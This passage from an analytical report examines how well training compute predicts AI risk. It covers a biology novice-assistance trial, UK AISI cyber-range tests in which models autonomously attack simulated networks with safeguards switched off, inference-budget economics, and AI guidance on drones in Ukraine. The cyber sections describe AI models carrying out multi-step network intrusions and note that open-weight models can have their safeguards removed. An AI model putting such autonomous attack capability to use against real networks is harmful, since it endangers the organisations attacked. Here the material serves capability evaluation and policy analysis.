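The index is hard to keep up to date because someone has to study each tool and new tools appear all the time. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static. It is building an observatory that will search for new tools and screen their technical descriptions automatically before experts review them. That would make the method faster, but it still couldn't begin until someone had described a tool. Heim and Koessler's argument for early warning therefore applies in biology too, though only to the few models large enough to trigger a warning.

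### A trial with novices

Training compute tends to understate the danger of specialised biological tools, but it can overstate the danger of general language models. The leading language models take far more compute to train than any biological model and outscore human experts on many biology tests, but this does not necessarily mean they can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, the largest of its kind so far (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers assigned 76 to use the internet without language models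 and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so refusals by those classifiers cannot explain the results. The staff who judged the work did not know which group each participant was in.

The participants had five tasks that together imitated the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that doctors use in gene therapy. The main question, registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

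| | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Chance could easily produce the difference in the first row. In cell culture, the group with language models did better, though not statistically significantly (P = 0.059), and finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the advantage in cell culture was significant (80% against 63%).

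Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They planned this post hoc analysis only after seeing that the original one would tell them little. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Within that range, the models could lower a novice's chances of success or more than double them. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% succeeded with the internet alone, that would mean a success rate of about 9% with language models, with a range from 4.5% to 15.5%.

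The language-model group also got further before failing. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the language-model group completed the step. So the models probably helped somewhat, mostly with getting started.

The language models helped much less with assembling DNA, which required correct sequences and materials, because they often got these wrong. Novices with language models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were no more likely to be correct than those of novices without them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. Over the weeks, the participants using language models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped.

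### How far the result reaches

Only nine of the 153 people finished, and two more completions in the language-model group would have put that group ahead. The team had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that language models made no difference to novices, but much stronger evidence against the dramatic improvement that many people expected.

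The trial also didn't compare large models with small ones. Participants in the language-model group could choose freely among models that differed greatly in training compute, so the results don't show whether more compute would have helped. But the trial found that models with very high biology test scores, which compute was supposed to predict, can make only a small difference to what beginners accomplish in the lab.

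The models have also changed. GPT-5 arrived only in the trial's later weeks, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tracks test results, reports that scores in biology have continued to rise. Higher scores alone don't show that newer models would help novices more, because models were already beating experts on some of these tests when the novices struggled. But better models do fix mistakes such as wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biological systems that make fewer of them. A repeat of the trial in 2026 might well find a larger effect on DNA assembly. It is less clear that it would find one on cell handling, because half the novices with only the internet learned that anyway, many more than the researchers had expected.

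Participants in the trial were given a laboratory, equipment and materials, which made some things easier than in real life, but they could work only during their sessions and could not ask anyone for help. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture of their work. A more practised group might have got more from the same models, although the heaviest users in the trial did not do clearly better than the rest.

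The largest gap in the evidence is about people who already have training. An expert can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and use the one good suggestion out of five. Hong and colleagues think this may explain why other studies found that AI systems sped up trained researchers' work, and they caution against using their own result as a worst-case estimate. The Belfer Center at Harvard likewise says the risk comes from combining AI models, biological data and the means to manufacture something. Epoch AI reports that developers of the leading language models now routinely test for dangerous biological abilities before release. However, testing the model alone does not account for the user's skill.

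The bacteriophage work shows how much that person can matter. Training Evo 2 took at most about a fiftieth of the compute in the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, one of the models available to the novices. Arc's scientists knew which data to train it on, which designs were worth making and how to test them, and they produced sixteen working viruses.

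## Cyber tests in which the running budget changes the result

A language model can do much of the practical work in computer security. An operator gives it a goal and access to a network, and the model runs commands, reads the results and uses them to choose the next command. How far it gets depends partly on how long the operator pays to run it, and training compute doesn't include that computation.

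### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built an exercise called The Last Ones to measure how well models carry out long attacks on a simulated company network. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and the attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking control of all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each step builds on earlier ones, so a model that gets stuck on one rarely reaches the later ones.

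The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, counting everything it reads and writes. That is far more text than a model can process at once, so the scaffold replaces older parts of the record with the model's own summary. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, add that the model gets feedback on whether it has finished the attack, but not on whether it is getting closer.

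AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first results to draw wide attention. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran in July on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.

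| Model | Released | Attempts completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | – | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

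According to the technology news site The Decoder, four publicly available closed models had completed the attack by July, and the strongest succeeded in six or seven out of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

With only ten attempts each, two equally good Mythos checkpoints would produce a split at least as uneven as three against six more than a third of the time. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence that the later checkpoint was stronger. This range includes industrial equipment, and the first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The later one finished three of its ten attempts. A record with one entry per model name would not show this change.

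The Last Ones is also easier to attack than a real, well-run network because it has no defenders, little defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access, but that the test doesn't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### One model, several budgets

Before Mythos, AISI and the security testing company Irregular studied how the same models perform with larger budgets. They used shorter tasks than The Last Ones, each testing a particular skill. Evaluators normally stopped such tests early to save money. Until late 2025, stopping early made little difference to the results, because older models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes.

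AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10. AISI later tested GPT-5.5 on six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

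The weights are the same in all these runs, and so is the training compute. It therefore can't explain why a model fails at one budget and succeeds at another. Nor can it explain why the first Mythos checkpoint finished The Last Ones three times and failed seven times with the same limit. A model chooses its words partly at random, and an early choice can lead it towards the goal or into hours of wasted work. (The two checkpoints may differ in training compute, since the later one presumably had more training, but Anthropic has not said how much.)

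The computation that makes the difference is tiny compared with training. For DeepSeek-V3, with its 37 billion active parameters, an attempt with 100 million tokens would take at most

2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^8 ≈ 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 450,000 times as much compute as the whole attempt, so adding the attempt to the model's compute count would barely change the total.

Over the range that AISI tested, success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If S is the success rate and T the number of tokens,

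S ≈ a + b × log2(T)

so each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points, b. AISI illustrates the stakes with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. (These are invented figures.) A 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, which makes b about 5.4 points. To reach 50% on the same line, the operator would need another 3.7 doublings, or about 660 million tokens. Early increases in the budget are cheap, while later ones quickly become expensive, and the line must flatten somewhere because success can't exceed 100%.

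How much a larger budget helps also depends on the kind of work. McFadyen and colleagues, who work mainly at AISI, gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
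| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The programming test already had a generous limit, which partly explains its small gain. The medical test didn't, so the extra tokens seem to have helped little there. In McFadyen and colleagues' data on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Their explanation is that extra computation helps when the model can search, try things out and check the results, as it can when it attacks a network.

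A test with a low token limit can still be useful for tracking progress over time. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens for this purpose, because without it the newest models solve nearly every task and the results no longer distinguish between them. But a score under that limit is a poor guide to what a well-funded user could do.

### What a fixed sum of money buys

Suppose a company wants to find out whether an AI model can break into a copy of its own network, and it has $255 to spend. The price is $0.85 per million tokens, which is what AISI paid on average when it ran Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones. The company can buy a few long attempts or many short ones. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of k attempts does is

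1 − (1 − p)^k

The success rates in the second column below are invented, and every attempt is assumed to use its whole budget.

| Tokens per attempt | Success per attempt | Cost per attempt | Attempts for $255 | Chance of at least one success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | $8.50 | 30 | 26% | $850 |
| 50 million | 20% | $42.50 | 6 | 74% | $213 |
| 100 million | 30% | $85 | 3 | 66% | $283 |

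A long attempt is the most likely to succeed, but the company does best with six medium ones. With only $85, it could choose between one long attempt (30%) and two medium ones (36%). The last column shows the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, a measure that Irregular proposed. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks this measure first fell and then rose as the budget grew, much as it does here. Attempts that are too short almost never succeed, and ones that are too long mostly prolong runs in which the model has already gone wrong.

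Price can matter more than either choice. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For $255, the company could make 214 such attempts with V4-Pro. If each had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 88%, higher than anything in the table.

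V4-Pro may not have even that chance. On The Last Ones, it completed fewer steps on average than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older, and if its true chance is zero, 214 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. A test with ten attempts can't distinguish a zero chance from a small one, because a model with a 1% chance would fail all ten about 90% of the time. For an expensive model, the difference between 0% and 1% hardly matters, since nobody would pay for hundreds of attempts.

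Repeated attempts also help more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised average success from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, where a model works step by step on a computer much as it does in a cyber test, splitting raised success only from 66% to 72%, and only when the total budget was large. The newest models gained least from separate attempts, and some did worse. The comparison didn't include the cyber tests, so the best way to divide a budget on The Last Ones is uncertain.

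Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. That is easy in these tests, since the software confirms that the model has reached its goal. It would be much harder with 214 draft legal opinions, because a lawyer would have to read them all.

### Tools and scaffolds

Scaffolds also change results. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with and without tools and found that it did significantly better with them, though its training compute was the same. Part of the gain may come from a larger running budget, because a model that uses tools has more to read and do. The researchers also cite Claude Code, which makes an ordinary Claude model a much more capable programmer by connecting it to other software.

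AISI deliberately uses a simple scaffold and says that a stronger one would raise its scores, so its figures are closer to a minimum than a maximum. An attacker or a security company with a better scaffold might get better results from the same model. Building such a scaffold takes skill, and outsiders can't see how good it is.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

After Mythos Preview appeared, some people argued that its lead was smaller than it looked, because small open-weight models could recognise some of the same software flaws. Others objected that the small models had been given the relevant code, and that finding it is the hard part.

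An invented example shows why the objection matters. A program has 20,000 functions (separate blocks of code), one of which contains a serious flaw. Two models each identify flawed functions 90% of the time, but a small model raises a false alarm on 5% of sound functions and the other on only 0.1%. On the whole program, the small model raises about 1,000 false alarms and the other about 20. If each takes an engineer half an hour to check, that is 500 hours of work for the small model and ten for the other. A test that uses only the flawed function would make both models look equally good.

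The search is hard because the model must decide which suspicions deserve attention and notice flaws that arise only when distant parts of a program interact. Reading the code isn't the obstacle, since at 2,000 tokens per function the whole program comes to 40 million tokens, less than half the budget of one attempt at The Last Ones. A good scaffold could help a small model choose among its suspicions by testing them automatically. So the original claim may be right about some flaws, particularly for a user with a good scaffold or a rough idea of where to look. But to show that a small model can replace Mythos, someone would have to give both models whole programs and count the false alarms as well as the discoveries.

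Larger open-weight models have done well on tests closer to real work. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). GLM-5.2 was among the strongest open-weight models, so its results are weak evidence of what small ones can do. Graphistry also suspected that its developer, Z.ai, had distilled it from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 without permission. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suspicion remains unproven. If Graphistry is right, GLM-5.2's training compute figure omits the compute used to train those two models.

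Exploiting a flaw is also difficult. The British and American institutes also ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which gives the model a flaw and tests whether it can show that an attacker could use it. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin even though it didn't have to find the flaws itself.

### Four to seven months behind

AISI estimates that the best Chinese open-weight models it had tested by mid-2026 trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025, its internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months. (Epoch's estimate of about three months, mentioned earlier, covers general ability.)

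The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the open-weight model that matches it. On AISI's shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the knowledge for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the shorter tasks because it has few cyber ranges to test on.

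Kimi K3 then reached step 17 on average, one step further than Opus 4.6 had managed five months earlier, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. So an open-weight model could finish The Last Ones, at least occasionally, about three months after any model first did. The strongest closed models completed it in six or seven of ten attempts.

Safeguards and price also affect what a user can obtain. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards off, but the public versions refuse many such requests. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so a malicious user might get further with Kimi K3 than with a stronger model that refuses to help. Open-weight models appeal to legitimate users because they cost less. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, though AISI ran the open-weight models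 through other providers and warns that real costs may differ.

### When a larger budget doesn't help

One point in favour of compute counts is that each new cyber ability appeared first at Anthropic or OpenAI, two of the developers with the most computing power. No weaker model got there first by using a larger running budget. McFadyen and colleagues analysed five models' results on The Last Ones. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, stopped making progress well before it had used its 100 million tokens. The later Mythos checkpoint also levelled off, but near the top, while the three models released between them were still improving at the limit.

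Newer models generally did better because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Better training increased what a model could do with a given running budget, and the strongest models benefited most from large budgets. Testing every model with the same small budget will therefore underestimate the strongest models' advantage. This effect makes the developers with the most compute look less capable than they are.

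AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, shows both effects. It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that these two models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs needed at least 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have stopped them before they finished.

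The two successful models still differed in cost and speed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. These figures would not apply to a well-guarded company, because the range had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

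As with GPT-6 Astra, there seems to be no public training-compute figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, so nobody outside the two companies can check whether the models that got furthest were trained with the most compute.

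## Military AI that must answer in time

Training compute is a very poor predictor of how well AI works on drones. A drone approaching a moving vehicle has only a few seconds. In Ukraine, both sides put small vision models on drones, where the software must react within a fraction of a second and often has no working radio link. Other tasks allow more time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into AISI's hardest simulated network, and the result was as useful as it would have been after one hour. Military headquarters use AI to sort intelligence and draft plans, and an answer that takes a minute is still useful there. Training compute should be a better predictor for headquarters work, although the published tests don't show how much better.

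### Why the computer is on the drone

Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer using live video from the drone's camera. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report that draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, attributes pilots' frequent misses to radio jamming, hills and buildings that block the signal, and delays in the video.

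Ukrainian companies therefore sell modules for "last-mile" guidance. The pilot picks a target, and software on the drone tracks it and steers the final stretch, even if the link fails. DroneXL (2026) stresses that with one such system, made by the company The Fourth Law, a human still finds the target and commits to the strike.

The alternative would be to send the video to a data centre, where a far larger model could examine it. The distance a drone covers while it waits for an answer is

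distance = speed × delay

At 25 metres a second, slightly above the top speed of 80 km/h that Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives for a drone with The Fourth Law's module, this works out as follows:

Data centre, one-second round trip: 25 × 1 = 25 metres

Onboard computer, one video frame: 25 × 0.033 ≈ 0.8 metres

CSIS reports that pilots face delays of two to three seconds, during which a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 50 to 75 metres. Such delays are very long for a direct radio link, so the figure probably describes bad conditions. Software can predict where a vehicle on a straight road will be, so a drone that flies 25 metres before it gets a correction won't necessarily miss by that much. The prediction fails when the driver brakes or turns.

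A bigger cluster shortens only one part of the delay. Suppose that sending the video and returning the command take 0.9 seconds and the model takes 0.1. A cluster ten times as fast cuts the total from 1 second to 0.91, and the drone still covers nearly 23 metres. A better-trained model might recognise the vehicle more reliably, but in a picture that is already out of date. If a jammer cuts the link, no answer arrives at all. (The officials who doubted in 2000 that clusters could give rapid solutions in battle were worried about delays between processors, which are much shorter.)

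### A few hundred dollars of computing

The Fourth Law's module, the TFL-1, consists of a camera and a small computer and costs about $50 to $100, according to CSIS. The company does not appear to have published the module's computing power or power draw. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) reports that a complete drone with the module costs 18,500 hryvnias, which is about $450 at the exchange rate implied elsewhere in the article.

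The Russian hardware is better documented, because Ukraine has recovered it. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin in the V2U, a Russian drone that can search for and select targets by itself. Nvidia sells these small computers for robots and cameras. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* counts four Russian weapon families that use them and gives a starting price of $249. It is unclear which version the V2U carries. The table compares two Jetson Orin versions with the H100, using Nvidia's figures.

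| | Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | Jetson Orin NX 16GB | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised peak, 8-bit with sparsity (trillion operations per second) | 67 | 157 | 3,958 |
| Memory (GB) | 8 | 16 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 102 | 102 | 3,350 |
| Power (watts) | 7–25 | 10–40 | up to 700 |

The smaller module's peak speed is less than a fiftieth of the H100's, but that is plenty to follow an object in a video. A small open-source vision model needs about 10 billion operations per frame. At 30 frames a second, that is 0.3 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of the module's peak.

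The deadline also limits how large the model can be. In 33 milliseconds the module can read at most

102 GB/s × 0.033 s ≈ 3.4 GB

from its memory. At one byte per parameter, a model that uses all its weights on every frame can therefore have at most about 3.4 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B would need four seconds per frame if it fitted, and it is fifty times too big to fit.

Small models are also cheap to train. If a developer trains the vision model on 100,000 labelled images and goes through them 100 times, with the usual threefold cost for the forward and backward passes, the total is

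3 × 10^10 × 10^5 × 100 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP

which is about a thirty-millionth of the EU's threshold. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do it in 13 minutes. Vision training usually runs less efficiently than that, and developers train many versions, but they need a server for it and not a large cluster.

American controls on AI chips don't cover this equipment. Even if the advertised speed counted in full, the smaller module's total processing performance would be 67 × 8 = 536, a third of the lowest threshold. Separate restrictions on trade with Russia have not kept the modules out. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that one found in a Russian cruise missile dates from March 2025. Nvidia told reporters that it does not sell the modules in Russia and cannot track resold ones.

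A national total of installed compute would barely register such weapons. Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024. If every one of them had carried the smaller Jetson module, their combined peak would have been

2,000,000 × 67 / 3,958 ≈ 34,000 H100s

or less than a sixth of the number of chips in Colossus 1.

### The reported hit rates

Frontline operators told CSIS that small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed in only 10 to 15% of missions, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. CSIS also reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It describes this as a three- to fourfold increase, although the midpoints of those ranges give a fivefold one. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, but nobody seems to have published a trial supporting them.

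The manufacturers' claims are similar but less consistent. According to Defence Matters, company figures for the TFL-1 show two to four times as many hits for about 10% more money, and no independent test data exist. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a hit rate of around 80%. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the first ten test launches all hit. A system with a true hit rate of 80% would hit ten out of ten about one time in nine, so the result is consistent with that figure, but ten launches are too few to distinguish 80% from 95%.

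These numbers probably overstate how well the technology works. Pilots may save the modules for large vehicles in the open, which are easier to hit. The definition of success is also loose. CSIS explains that the software gets a drone within a "reasonable radius" and often cannot strike a particular part of a tank, so some hits disable a vehicle without destroying it. Most of the sources make or use the product. Ukrainska Pravda reports that soldiers receive extra reward points, which they can spend on equipment, for each confirmed strike with a TFL-1, so units have an incentive to credit the module. The CSIS interviews are from before March 2025, and Russia has had time to adapt since then.

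The module would be worth buying even if only the lowest claim were true, though. Without it, the drone would cost about 16,800 hryvnias, and at a 15% hit rate each hit would cost 112,000. If the module only doubled the rate to 30%, a hit would cost 62,000, and at 75% it would cost 25,000. The module adds about 10% to the drone's price, so it would pay for itself once it raised the hit rate by the same proportion.

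The Russian systems go further and choose their own targets, at least in the final stretch, but there is no comparable hit rate for them. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone with a Jetson Orin killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to a New York Times investigation relayed by Tom's Hardware. Operators had sent it towards the station, and onboard software selected the final aim point, but the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way and hit a wall. The evidence that it was flying itself comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and from specialists who examined the wreckage. They point to the lack of control antennas and to unencrypted data on the module, which included terrain images and the kinds of object the software should attack. Nvidia confirmed only that the hardware was its own.

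### What holds the drones back

More training compute would not remove the main obstacles that CSIS describes. Many drones carry cheap analogue cameras with poor resolution, and fog, snow and darkness degrade the image further. A larger model can interpret a poor image more accurately, but it can't detect a vehicle that the camera didn't capture.

Battle data are harder to get than computing power, and they go out of date. In 2022 a volunteer team called Avengers, which later joined Ukraine's defence ministry, trained models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads to follow Russian columns. Then the Russians withdrew from the north, vehicles stopped moving freely along roads, and the models became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone footage, which volunteers and companies helped to label. It also kept a separate set of images, including camouflaged vehicles, to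 test models before anyone relied on them. The team found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single large one.

Zvook is a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. Its developers need about a week of recordings before they can train it to recognise a new type. If training then takes an hour, a cluster ten times as fast would save only 54 minutes of a process that takes about a week.

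Foreign companies with ample computing power have failed for reasons unrelated to compute. The American manufacturer Skydio sent Ukraine its X2 drone, which it had designed to US military requirements from the early 2010s. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers defeated it. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement.

Production has been another limit. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the number it built that year. Orders have since grown. Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion to deliver 33,000 AI drone strike kits to Ukraine* describes a $50 million contract paid for by the Pentagon, or about $1,500 a kit. *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering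 50,000 drones with Auterion's guidance system in July 2026. Fitting each type of module to each type of drone also takes time, several weeks to a month for one Ukrainian product, according to CSIS.

The software itself relieves only the shortage of trained pilots. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day, while flying an FPV drone manually takes extensive practice.

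### Sorting intelligence

Away from the front, the supply of computing power does limit what military AI can do. Ukraine's defence ministry runs a service called VEZHA, which streams live drone video to analysts. Its AI can also analyse recorded footage, but this takes so much computation that the team reserves it for the most difficult videos, such as those from high altitude. With more chips, the team could analyse more footage this way, and a delay of a few minutes would often do no harm.

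The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. It puts satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map, and uses computer vision to suggest objects for people to check. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of CSET reported that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could use it to do targeting work comparable to that of a cell of some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes from exercises and from the unit's own account, and much else about military software had improved in those twenty years.

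Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an officer could approve about 80 targets an hour with Maven and about 30 without it. It also reported that soldiers in the same corps identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's algorithms, or less than 30% in snow. Most of the gain in speed seems to have come from having the information in one place, not from better target recognition. Approving more targets per hour also leaves an officer less time to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

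These results were for vision models. Palantir has since added large language models to its products, and in November 2024 it announced with Anthropic that it would offer the Claude models to American intelligence and defence agencies. Models with more training compute have generally done better at summarising reports and answering questions about them.

### Planning against the clock

The US Air Force tested machine-made plans in 2025 in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second, DASH-2, held in Las Vegas in August, the machines gave recommendations in less than 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without them, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The US Department of War reports that two companies' software each produced more than 6,000 solutions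 to about 20 problems in an hour and was about as accurate as people. One algorithm gave valid recommendations 70% of the time, and the department says one adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%.

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the machines were about 400 times as fast as human staff but that not all their plans would have worked. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that a person would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future".

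DASH-3 followed in the autumn, with tools from six developers and planners from the United States, Canada and Britain, according to Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners* (2026). The problems included rerouting aircraft after damage to a base and defending a disabled ship. Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives these results:

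| | Time to produce plans | Viable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | under 1 minute | 97% (best tools) |
| Human planners | about 19 minutes | 48% |

The comparison sets the best machines against typical people. With six developers competing, the best result will look better than the average, which the Air Force announcement doesn't give. The Air Force was also judging its own programme. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiments, said his team saw no hallucinations (invented facts). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, where planning algorithms made subtle errors. A staff officer in a hurry would be most likely to miss errors of that kind.

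Checking reduces the machine's speed advantage. If an officer needs ten minutes to check any plan, the machine's plan is ready in 11 minutes and the human one in 29, so the advantage falls from nineteenfold to less than threefold. The advantage is larger when only viable plans are counted, because more of the machine's plans are viable. The average time per viable plan is 11 minutes for the machine and 60 for the humans. The large number of options in DASH-2 is less useful than it sounds, because checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take 100 hours, and if 30% were invalid, officers would have to find and reject 1,800 of them.

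A deadline of several minutes leaves enough time to use a large model. At 50 tokens per second, a language model can write 3,000 tokens in one minute and 57,000 in nineteen, enough for long reasoning. A military with better-trained models might well get better plans. DASH doesn't show this, however, because the published results don't include what kind of software the companies used or how much compute went into it. The companies had only two weeks to develop their software for DASH-2, and one adjustment would have improved an algorithm by 20 points, which suggests that fitting the software to the task mattered a great deal.

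Headquarters also depend on communication links, even if they can tolerate more delay than a drone. A staff that loses its connection to a distant data centre needs a model that runs on its own servers. If those servers can't hold the largest models, the staff might have to switch to a smaller one during the battle.

### From national compute to military power

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will require millions of chips, and that export controls can keep China from getting them. Such AI would bring very fast advances in science and technology, including some with military uses. Because AI can help build better AI, a temporary lead might become a lasting one. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the controls, but the argument should still be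 judged on its merits.

The claim about chips is well supported for the very best models, which have come from companies with enormous clusters. It is much weaker for models slightly behind them, such as DeepSeek-V3 and the Chinese open-weight models that trailed by only months on AISI's cyber tasks. A lead of a few months helps more in a cyber attack, which can use a new model the day it is ready, than with equipment that takes a year to manufacture and issue.

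The argument is weakest where it moves from better AI to a stronger military. Drone guidance in Ukraine depended on footage from that war, cheap cameras, factories and soldiers who knew how to use the result. Amodei partly conceded this point when he warned that if the two countries had equally good AI, China might pull ahead because of its larger industrial base and its ability to direct more people and money to military uses. But if industry can decide the outcome when AI is equal, it can also offset some of a lead in AI. Only a very large lead, such as the one he expected from systems that can do most scientific work, would make that offset unimportant.

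Nobody can yet test whether a temporary lead would become lasting. If AI began to improve itself quickly, compute would matter far more than it has in Ukraine, because the country with more chips could run more of the research.

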